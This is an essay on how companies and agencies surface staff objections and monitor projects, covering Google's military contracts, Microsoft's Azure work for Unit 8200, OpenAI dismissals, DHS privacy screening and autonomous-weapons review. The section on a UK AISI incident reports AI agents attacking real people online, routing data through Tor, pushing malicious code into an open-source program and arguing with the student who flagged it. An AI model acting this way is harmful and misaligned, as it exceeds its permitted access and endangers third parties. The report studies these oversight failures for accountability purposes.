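When Google agreed in September 2017 to help the Pentagon use AI to identify objects in drone video, some of its executives already expected trouble. Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google's cloud business, told colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI", according to emails that The New York Times published in May 2018. She thought that weaponized AI was probably the most sensitive topic in the field and that the press would use it to damage Google.

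Google did well at detecting the problem early. About six months before outsiders found out about the contract, someone senior recognized what they would object to and told people who could stop the contract. But the executives treated the likely objections as a publicity problem, and Google went ahead without an announcement.

Early in 2018, Bloomberg later reported, nine influential engineers at Google surprised their superiors by refusing to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive government work. Staff then began discussing Maven on internal mailing lists, and within days the press reported on it. According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition, which began by stating that Google should not be in the business of war, and at least 12 resigned. On June 1, Diane Greene,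 who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019.

The signatories were only about 5% of Google's staff, and other employees thought it was right to help the American military. But many of the people who objected were hard to replace, and Google had to treat their support as a condition of doing the work. Its leaders could have learned this in September 2017 by asking a few dozen engineers in confidence. They might have worried that asking would cause a leak, but the project and the emails leaked anyway.

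A former employee who resigned over Project Maven said that Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). This made it harder for staff to organize a protest, and it also deprived leaders of a place to see objections forming.

### The classified contract of 2026

By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

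Google's staff had some warning that their company might follow. Managers told DeepMind employees at a January meeting that more military agreements were coming, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). But Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that senior managers spent March assuring him that Google's leaders cared about the issue and would not sign such a deal. He circulated a memo explaining why he thought they would sign one.

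Turner tried several ways to reach people who could stop it. He emailed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and two other executives about a related matter, Google's contracts with immigration agencies, and got no reply. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with draft contract terms and a plan for a seven-member review body. The body would advise on contracts in private and could delay each one by up to ten days. If executives overrode the body, all of the company's AI staff would learn of it from a yearly report.

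On April 1 Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy officials evaluate it. They passed him to their staff, who liked it but said an answer would take months. Turner asked the officials to decide whether Hassabis should see it again, and they did not reply. This is only Turner's account, and he allows that there may have been a legitimate reason he didn't know about.

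On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees sent CEO Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google could not see what the Pentagon did with its models on a classified network, so no promise about their use would mean much. They also wanted a permanent ethics board, with employees on it, to evaluate military deals.

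Google signed the contract the same day, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. The company did not announce it to staff. In that day's internal newsletter, Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, wrote about the lawful use of AI but did not mention the deal. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 p.m., and others learned of it from news stories colleagues shared. They had known about the negotiations, but the signing and the terms surprised them.

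The contract says Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI wrote in a post quoted by Transformer that "should not" creates no enforceable duty.

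Google said that giving the government access to its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. In a memo to staff the next day, Walker wrote that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies, according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. Google had also seen from Anthropic's treatment what might happen if it refused, and its main competitors had already signed. It could hardly have negotiated such a contract in front of its whole staff, but that doesn't explain why it failed to tell them on the day it signed.

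The letter arrived on the day of signing, too late to be an early warning, but Hassabis and Dean had heard the objections weeks before. Google went ahead anyway, as it had with Maven, and this time it did not back down. The contract drew less public attention than OpenAI's similar one, for which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologized. Staff protests are therefore an imperfect predictor of how outsiders will react, and Google's leaders may have judged the public mood better than their employees did.

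Opposition to Google's military contracts led to resignations and a union drive. A Google director resigned over the contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Turner left on June 9, as he recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, and published a longer account on July 15. Dean left by early August, though nothing public links his departure to the contract. Of the British DeepMind staff in the Communication Workers Union who voted, 98% supported seeking union recognition (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Their demands included an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds (Outlook Business, *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership*).

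### Gagged and deleted

Google told the BBC in October 2026 that it had dedicated channels where employees could safely raise concerns, and strict policies against retaliation. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who resigned that month over Google's military work, described colleagues who were afraid for their careers. The Next Web reported that about a third of the people who signed the April letter had asked to remain anonymous for fear of reprisals. Signature counts are a poor measure of opinion when people are afraid to sign. Leaders may learn more from who signed, since over 20 of the signatories were senior managers with a lot to lose.

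Liguori had also tried to raise Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused to let her discuss it at a team meeting. She says that when she posted news articles in internal channels, Google deleted those that contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language. Outside critics were using the same word, so managers who delete it lose a chance to see their project as those critics do, though a company may reasonably want to keep a bitter political argument out of its work channels.

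Liguori's contract banned her from disparaging Google for the rest of her life. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google said it would ease the terms for new hires after DeepMind researchers protested that the clause could silence warnings about AI. In November, an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticized the company after leaving.

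OpenAI had dealt with this in May 2024, when Vox reported that departing employees could lose their shares in the company if they refused to promise never to criticize it. Altman said he had not known about the threat and should have. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take back shares. As with the health institute's director, his signature did not prove what he had understood. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

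### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

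The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

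Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting unreleased models, and a researcher could break a rule while raising a valid concern. It is also too early to say how much the firings have silenced anyone, because most people who have publicly described the effect have a stake in the dispute.

Colleagues can become more cautious without knowing whether Korbak or OpenAI is right. A researcher who believes that Korbak was fired for talking to an evaluator will avoid evaluators. One who believes OpenAI's account may still be unsure which messages count as mishandling information, so the safest course is to send none. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing, at least to its own staff, a list of what they may tell an outside evaluator and whom to ask when in doubt. The list would also make it easier to show that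 a future dismissal was for some other reason.

### Making an objection usable

Leaders can learn from an objection only if someone dares to raise it and the person who receives it acts on it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

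If a report is completely anonymous, nobody can ask the reporter a question. Anonymity may not work at all in a team of five, where everybody can guess who wrote the complaint. In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers who make a mistake or see a danger can write to NASA. NASA may phone them for details, and it removes their names before adding the report to a database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, does not learn who they are. An AI company whose engineers don't trust its internal channels could likewise have an outside law firm or a university take reports from its staff.

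The reports also need to go to a named person who can stop a project or demand an answer from somebody who can. Turner knew whom he needed to reach but had to guess how to approach them. In the second half of March he spent about a week trying to go through managers, then messaged Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, directly, expecting at worst a reminder to go through his manager next time. Hassabis gave him a sensible answer, but the two officials who were supposed to evaluate the proposal had no deadline, and nobody was checking whether they had done it. Since 2025, Microsoft has had a channel for staff concerns about how it develops and deploys technology, and California requires the largest AI developers to report some staff disclosures to their directors.

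The US State Department has tried requiring replies to staff who object. Since 1971, diplomats who disagree with a policy have been able to write to the secretary of state's planning staff through the Dissent Channel. The channel's rules call for an acknowledgment within two working days and, normally, a substantive reply within 30 to 60. Managers may not punish anybody for using it. In 2016, 51 officials used the channel to urge military strikes against the Syrian government. Their memo leaked, and the policy did not change.

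A similar rule at a large company would attract trivial complaints and personal grudges. The company could require a full reply only when several employees raise the same concern, or when one of them recommends stopping a project, and send everyone else a short acknowledgment. Sixty working days would also have been too slow for Turner, who wrote to Hassabis less than four weeks before Google signed. When a contract is pending, the company could set the deadline for an answer before it signs.

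Google might well have signed anyway, but somebody would have had to give Pichai the objections and write a dated reply explaining why the company was overruling them. If the Pentagon later used Google's models in a way that horrified the public, that reply would show what the company's leaders knew when they agreed.

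## Monitoring projects after approval

Even if Google had put such a reply on file, the Pentagon could have found new uses for the models a week later. Most of the mechanisms covered so far involve reviewing a project once, based on a description, and nobody checks later whether that description is still accurate.

Project descriptions go out of date for several reasons. A project can drift, as Duke's did when the team filmed outdoors. A customer may have described its plans vaguely or wrongly. Events can change how a service looks, as when a war starts and storing a military's data raises harder questions. The AI inside an unchanged project can also improve until precautions that suited an older model are no longer enough.

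Suppose the health institute's director had insisted on a neutral voice for the pill reminders, and a year later the laboratory went back to cloning the voices of dead spouses. The director could find out from the phone bill, without listening to any calls. A pill reminder lasts about a minute, so many twenty-minute calls would be a reason to ask what the widows were talking about.

### Watching without reading

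Cloud companies, which rent out storage and computing, generally promise not to read what their customers store, since few hospitals or banks would use them otherwise. But they keep their own records about every customer.

| Record | What a change in it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Storage volume | The customer is keeping far more than its stated purpose needs |
| Bills for particular services | The customer has begun transcribing or translating on a large scale |
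| Contracts and requests for new work | The purpose has grown beyond what reviewers approved |
| Staff emails and messages | Engineers are building something the reviewers never heard about |
| Network traffic | A system is contacting outsiders it has no reason to contact |

None of these records can show for certain what a customer is doing. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that leaked Microsoft documents suggest the Israeli military was keeping 11,500 terabytes on the company's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025. That is enough for about 200 million hours of phone calls, or for a year of high-definition video from nearly 600 security cameras at a typical 5 megabits per second. The volume alone would justify asking what the customer is doing, and there is more reason to ask if the customer is also billed for translation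 or if its job is to intercept communications.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Some of that data belonged to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence service, which resembles the US National Security Agency. The unit had once stored the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. With Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, it could store the calls of millions. Microsoft's response took nearly five years from the first high-level meeting:

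- November 2021: Yossi Sariel, who headed the unit, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate area inside Azure.
- October 2023: Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began. In the following weeks Microsoft gave the Israeli government limited emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.
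- Spring 2025: Staff protested against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. Several interrupted a speech by its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, according to Combs (2025), in *Microsoft Gaza accusations*.
- May 2025: Microsoft announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. It also acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, as Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported. The same month, an engineer interrupted a speech by Nadella.
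- July 2025: Sixty investors, who together held $80 million of Microsoft's shares, asked it to review how it monitored customers who misuse its AI.
- August 6, 2025: The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call revealed the store of phone calls. Intelligence sources said officers had used it to plan airstrikes. Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.
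- September 25, 2025: Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It had told Israel's defense ministry late the week before, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.
- May 2026: Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli sales office was leaving.
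- June 4, 2026: Microsoft published a final summary with five changes to its procedures, a date that Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, confirm.

Staff had warned about the relationship months before the Guardian's report, and Microsoft had looked into it. That first review was meant to detect problems early.

### Why the first review missed it

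In its May statement, Microsoft (2025) said its reviewers could not see software running on customers' own machines or the Israeli government's work with other cloud companies. Neither gap explains the failure, because the servers in the Netherlands were Microsoft's own. The second review found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report in under six weeks. Smith told staff that it used financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening any of the ministry's files. Much of that evidence must already have existed in May.

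The first review mostly examined whether the technology had harmed people in Gaza, and the second examined mass surveillance. But the first also concluded that the ministry had complied with Microsoft's terms of service, which prohibit using Azure to store recordings from mass surveillance of civilians.

A more likely explanation is that the first reviewers asked the wrong people. They interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, but the Guardian reported that their conclusion relied on assurances from staff in Israel, which executives at headquarters had begun to doubt, according to Arab News. Several of the employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had posted online that they had served in the unit or were reservists in it. The executives worried that some of them had concealed information from the reviewers, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft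 launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*.

That suspicion may be unfair to some of the employees. Nobody has shown publicly that any particular employee lied, and having served in a unit is not evidence of lying for it. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's local executives were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was, though the source thought they could easily have guessed from requests to store audio files. An employee might truthfully have said that the customer had never mentioned phone calls. Whether or not anyone lied, the reviewers had asked the people who ran the account if anything was wrong with it, and the bills would have been better evidence.

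The investigators in the second review also knew what to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. This was true of the intelligence officers' accounts of what the unit did with the recordings. But the Guardian had also obtained Microsoft's own documents. According to these, the unit had told the company it meant to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material, and Microsoft's engineers were in daily contact with the unit.

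Documents from 2023 also recorded that the unit hoped to increase its stored data tenfold within a few years. This was a warning sign that might have led a reviewer to ask what additional data an intelligence agency planned to collect. Microsoft treated it as a sales forecast, estimating in these documents that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

The customer's lawyers saw the danger earlier. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned in an internal opinion that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. Nobody has suggested that Microsoft saw the opinion, but someone who knew what the data was could predict the trouble three years before newspapers reported it.

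### What the chief executive knew

Accounts of the 2021 meeting conflict. According to +972 Magazine, Sariel won Nadella's support for the separate area in Azure. In leaked summaries, Nadella describes the partnership as "critical" for Microsoft and commits resources to it. A senior source in the unit said Sariel boasted of the connection.

Microsoft says Nadella attended for only ten minutes and had one later contact with Sariel, a condolence card Sariel sent after Nadella's son died. It says the meeting was about protecting Israel from cyberattacks, and that the unit wanted to assess how secure its data would be in Azure. The company denied that its leaders supported the surveillance project and said it had never known that anyone was using its services to collect civilians' calls.

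These accounts may be compatible. Nadella could have welcomed a large customer without learning what it would store, and according to +972 Magazine, the summaries of the meeting do not mention Palestinians. Globes' *Microsoft president* notes that Microsoft learned in 2021 of the plan to move 70% of the unit's data, but that it is unclear whether the plan covered phone calls. No public document shows that Nadella knew what the unit would store.

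But the customer was an agency whose main work is intercepting communications, so anyone who heard that it wanted to move most of its data had good reason to ask whose communications the data contained. If nobody at headquarters asked, Microsoft's leaders were in much the same position as the health institute's director who signed off on "personalization". The Israeli military's account is harder to believe. After the story came out, it said Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. Seven weeks later, Microsoft announced that it had found evidence that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands.

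### Departures and new rules

Alon Haimovich left as head of Microsoft Israel in May 2026 after four years in the job, so he had taken over after the 2021 meeting. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that investigators from headquarters had visited Israel and questioned him about a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the Israeli office's governance department also left. According to ArcaMax, neither Haimovich nor Microsoft gave a reason for his departure, and the company said only that he was starting "a new professional path".

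If Globes is right, word of the problem did not get past the local office. Microsoft temporarily put the Israeli office under Microsoft France instead of regional managers in Dubai. A new manager abroad may ask harder questions, but still depends on what local staff choose to report.

The five changes in Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cover more than the Israeli contracts:

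1. Improve the human rights review that national security work goes through before Microsoft signs a contract.
2. Look more closely at how the company manages staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments.
3. Periodically review its policies on national security and acceptable use, and how it applies them, when the work expands or events change.
4. Give staff clearer guidance on acceptable uses, including when and how to pass questions up.
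5. Give staff more ways to raise concerns, including the channel opened in 2025, which accepts anonymous reports.

The second change addresses employees with foreign clearances, who may be legally barred from telling headquarters what the customer is doing. Encouraging them to speak up will not solve this, and Microsoft has not said what will. One option is to send such projects only to offices where someone with the authority to refuse them also holds the clearance.

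The third change matters most for monitoring, since no reviewer in 2021 could have known about the coming war. But the summary does not say how often Microsoft will repeat its review, what would prompt an extra one, or who could suspend a contract as a result. Microsoft says its human rights team is reexamining the triggers and working on clearer escalation routes.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that the summary omits the staff departures and that nobody examined the contents of the military's data. Microsoft could not have examined them without breaking a promise to its customers, but this means it disabled the services based on indirect evidence. EFF, a digital rights group, sees the affair as a sign that companies can be held to their own human rights standards, at least in part.

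This may have changed little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded, because the unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Globes reported that Israeli defense units had since moved much of their computing to Amazon and Google, whose agreements with the Israeli government are believed to be hard for the companies to cancel unilaterally.

### An alert from the wrong alarm

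In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, discovered that its approved procedure had become unsafe. It was testing whether AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. The agents had access to the real internet, and the institute had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure everything the models could do.

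AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet between July 25 and 28, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source program.

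On the morning of July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The people running the tests began reading the agent's records within minutes. About an hour after the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The institute published its account on August 4, after telling GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of this happened.

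But outsiders had noticed first. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had spotted the malicious code and posted a public warning on the program's page. Reuters (2026) reported that he thought he was arguing with a human hacker and was shocked when AISI contacted him. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) matches him to an unnamed person in the institute's technical report. The program's developer agreed with Demir and rejected the code. GitHub had also suspended one of the agents' accounts.

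The institute's published timeline, which Willison (2026) describes, places Demir's warning during the agent's 34.5-hour run. The agent kept disputing the warning and, according to Digital Health Insights, stopped only when it reached its limit on how much text it could process. If the institute had noticed first, the warning, the dispute and the stop would all have had to fit into the hour after the alert, so the warning almost certainly came before the alert. The institute says its team detected the traffic after the fact.

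An outsider noticed the attack first, but the institute was the first to trace it to its own tests. Its leaders did not have to learn from a newspaper that those tests were attacking strangers, which is a better result than Microsoft's, though it depended partly on luck. The alarm that went off was built to detect data leaving the building in a suspicious way, and nobody had built one to monitor what the agents did. An agent that attacked the same people without using Tor might have finished its run unnoticed.

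Neither Demir nor GitHub could warn the institute because they did not know it was involved. Testers who connect agents to the internet could tell large sites beforehand which network addresses they will use and whom to call. This would take almost no effort, though it would not help when an agent disguises its traffic.

### A judgment nobody had revisited

The institute says it left internet access open because the agents needed to download tools and it did not expect them to direct attacks at real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, but acknowledges that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Nobody had told the agents not to attack real people, because this had not clearly been necessary with models trained to behave well.

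In this case only the models had changed, so a rule that sends a project back to reviewers when its purpose or methods change would not have applied. AISI already used finer controls on internet access in all its other evaluations, so the remedy was familiar and would have taken little effort. But the process did not require anyone to reconsider the original decision.

The institute now requires staff to justify internet access each time, where it used to be the default in these tests. It is also adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. Checking a sample of records afterwards would have been a poor substitute, because the emails would already have gone out. Staff reading 10 of the 122 runs at random would also have had about a 59% chance of picking at least one of the 10 with unauthorized actions, but only an 8% chance of reading any particular one, such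 as the worst.

It is unclear how many earlier incidents the institute missed. The institute is searching about 40,000 past runs for similar behavior, according to Digital Health Insights, and has asked METR, the testing organization that also figured in the OpenAI dismissals, to help with an independent review. Most organizations could do this kind of monitoring. When they find a problem, they can check their other approved projects for it.

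### Asking what a model is doing

A developer whose model runs on a government's classified network may not even have the billing records that Microsoft could check. In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude during the operation, but Axios could not confirm what Claude had done (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*). The military had access to Claude partly through Palantir, a software company with large Pentagon contracts.

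A senior official said an Anthropic executive then asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid, in a way that implied Anthropic might disapprove because people had been shot. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, an Anthropic spokesperson flatly denied this and said the company had discussed only routine, strictly technical matters with its partners. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that what the two companies said to each other remains unconfirmed. The Pentagon and Anthropic both had a motive to slant their accounts, because the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use.

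If the official's account is right, Anthropic learned that it had no reliable way to find out how the military used its model, and that asking was risky. The official said the question had "caused real concerns" in the department, and that the department would reconsider working with any company that might endanger an operation. If Anthropic's denial is right, the company didn't ask, and it is hard to see how it could have known how the model was used. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its rules in every case, but didn't say how the company had checked.

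The Pentagon reasonably objects to suppliers questioning secret operations one by one. Instead, a supplier and the Pentagon could agree beforehand on someone else to do the checking. The department's inspector general already handles secrets and investigated Total Information Awareness. Once a year, the inspector general could tell the company whether the military had kept to the agreed limits, without describing any operation. The company might not believe the answer, but it would be better than learning about a raid from the press.

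### When to look again

The simplest way to make sure somebody reviews a project again is to give every approval an end date. But if all of Microsoft's 1,900 or so sensitive cases were still running, yearly reviews would add nearly 160 cases a month to the 38 or so new ones, making the workload about five times as large. Reviewers with that much to do would soon be renewing approvals without reading the cases.

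A company could keep the end dates for the projects that worried its reviewers most, and review the others again only when something changes, such as a large rise in storage, a new type of service, a war in the customer's country, or a more capable model. Software can watch for the first two, because billing systems already record them. Someone has to be responsible for noticing the last two, and Microsoft found that the customer's account manager is a poor choice.

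Reviewers would also need to write down what they assumed when they approved the project, with numbers where possible. If Microsoft had recorded in 2021 that the unit wanted to test security and would need a certain amount of storage, anyone could later have compared that note with the bill. AISI could have written that it was leaving internet access open because no model it had tested had ever tried to deceive a stranger. Without such a note, a later reviewer can see that the project was approved but can't tell that the reason for approving it no longer holds.

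Customers have reasonable objections to this monitoring. A hospital may not want a supplier drawing conclusions from its bills, and a government may fear that a foreign company will switch off its systems in a crisis. Some will choose a supplier that watches less, as Israel's defense ministry seems to have done. The supplier also needs a contract that lets it act on what it finds. Microsoft could disable the unit's services because its standard terms applied to the ministry. A company that has signed away the right to cancel could spot the same problem early and still have to provide the service.

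## Screening every project and informing senior leaders

Leaders have the most freedom to change a project before anybody signs a contract or starts a pilot, but no director can read a thousand proposals. One solution is to require a short form for every project, so that specialists closely review only some projects and leaders review even fewer. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used such a form for about twenty years, and its failures are unusually well documented.

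### Five pages for every project

US agencies must write a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy a computer system that handles information about identifiable people. To find out which projects need one, DHS uses a shorter form, the privacy threshold analysis. The DHS Privacy Office's *Privacy Threshold Analysis (PTA)* (2007) is five pages long. Project staff describe the system and the personal information in it, but the privacy office decides whether they must write the full assessment.

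The privacy office publishes the full assessments, except those for some national security programs. In August 2026, the public learned from one of them that the Secret Service can build facial recognition galleries by hand from photographs it holds (Kimery, 2026, *DHS privacy assessment reveals scope of Secret Service HELIX surveillance system*). People may object to the system, but the department's leaders had the chance to read about it first.

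The form is only about personal information, so it would have let FutureMAP through. It also works only if somebody fills it in.

### ADVISE

In early 2003, while Congress was turning against Total Information Awareness, the research arm of DHS began developing similar software. ADVISE (Analysis, Dissemination, Visualization, Insight and Semantic Enhancement) searched large collections of data for connections among people, organizations and events. Its budget reached about $42 million by 2007.

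According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *ADVISE Could Support Intelligence Analysis More Effectively* (2007), three pilots began using live data, including personal information, between October 2004 and January 2005. Their managers sent in the short forms between June and November 2006. The privacy office then decided that all three needed full assessments.

Managers could have missed the rule without trying to hide anything. In 2003 the privacy office consisted of its chief and one assistant, and they concentrated on computer projects with a completed business case, the document that justifies the spending. ADVISE's managers didn't know they had to write one, so the office gave the program little attention. Privacy officials had also told them they didn't need to do anything in the early stages, and the managers assumed the offices supplying the data would handle the paperwork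 later.

In July 2006 the privacy office told Congress that ADVISE was only a tool, though using it with live data could count as data mining. The office didn't know that the pilots had been using live data for at least 18 months. It had received the first short form nine days earlier, months after the Christian Science Monitor described ADVISE in February.

Congress asked its auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review the program. In February 2007, GAO reported that DHS had not assessed the privacy risks, which included linking innocent people to terrorism and mistaking one person for another with a similar name. DHS shut down the pilots in March.

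That July, the DHS Privacy Office's *ADVISE Report* (2007) described two short-lived pilots that the inspector general had not counted. One, also run without the required assessment, had used immigration records to pick out foreign students with several driver's licenses. Staff had deleted the other pilot's data, and nobody could say whether it had included personal information. The inspector general had counted a biodefense system as a working ADVISE pilot, but the privacy office said the only version that would use ADVISE was on hold.

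DHS evidently had no reliable list of its own projects. The privacy office recommended going through the research arm's whole inventory, a necessary first step for any screening system. The easiest way to keep such a list complete is to tie it to something every project needs. If the finance department releases no money and the computing department opens no accounts without a registration form, projects get listed even when their managers don't know the rule.

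### Flagged, but still running

Even when DHS staff filled in the form, its warnings often failed to stop the work. The department's border, immigration and Secret Service agencies bought commercial records of where people's phones had been. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, reports in *CBP's Privacy Impact Assessment on Commercial Telemetry Data* that the border agency began collecting these records years before it completed either the short form or the full assessment. The three agencies ran at least 71,000 searches without approved full assessments in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, according to EPIC's *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections*. Two of them believed they could use the records as long as the short form was current and the full assessment was in progress. The Secret Service waited six months for approval and then decided that its operational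 needs came first.

Immigration investigators used devices that imitate phone towers to locate phones. They had an approved short form from April 2015 but no approved full assessment until January 2022, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2023).

As a simple remedy, the inspector general recommended in 2023 that every approved short form state that nobody may use the system until the full assessment is also approved. A similar dispute soon arose over Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration officers identify people by photographing their faces. EPIC (2025) wrote in a letter that the short form called for a full assessment and that the immigration agency had not done one specifically for the app.

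A register of concerns can pick up problems that do not appear on any form. The Human Brain Project, a European neuroscience program (2013–2023), let anyone, inside or outside the project, register an ethical concern, anonymously if they wished. Each part of the project had an ethics rapporteur to pass concerns on, and an independent advisory board could take them up or raise its own. *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP* (2023), written partly for the project's leaders, sorted the issues by area of work. In the pill-reminder example, the engineer who heard a widow talking to her dead husband could have used a register like this to bypass the head of the laboratory. It is unclear how often anyone used the Human Brain Project's register, or whether an entry ever stopped anything.

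### Senior signatures for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon requires senior leaders to approve some projects whether or not anybody has raised a concern. Since 2012, it has had rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding. If engineers substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment, it needs both approvals again.

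These rules have most of the features that other mechanisms lack. Named people with the power to refuse a project must decide in time, and they must review it again if it changes significantly. The official text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), includes a flow chart to determine whether a weapon needs the review. A working group helps prepare cases for the senior reviewers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

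But a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the review (Human Rights Watch 2023). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* took the absence of applicants as evidence that the process, with its three signatures and 11 extra requirements, was demanding. The absence could also mean that managers kept their weapons just outside the definition, for example by having a person approve each target. That is a good result unless the person only presses a button without really deciding, in which case it is a loophole. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) describes continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

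The review also does not cover early science and technology work, and the most advanced programs were still at that stage (Breaking Defense, 2023). A DARPA experiment could therefore run for years before anyone senior had to sign off on it.

The deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need. Critics rightly see this as a serious loophole in preventing dangerous weapons, but it matters less for informing leaders, because a deputy secretary who signs a waiver at least knows the weapon exists.

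### Reports that must reach directors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to pass some staff warnings to their leaders. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the most powerful models. They must give certain employees an anonymous way to report that the company has broken the law's other requirements, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it takes. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses.

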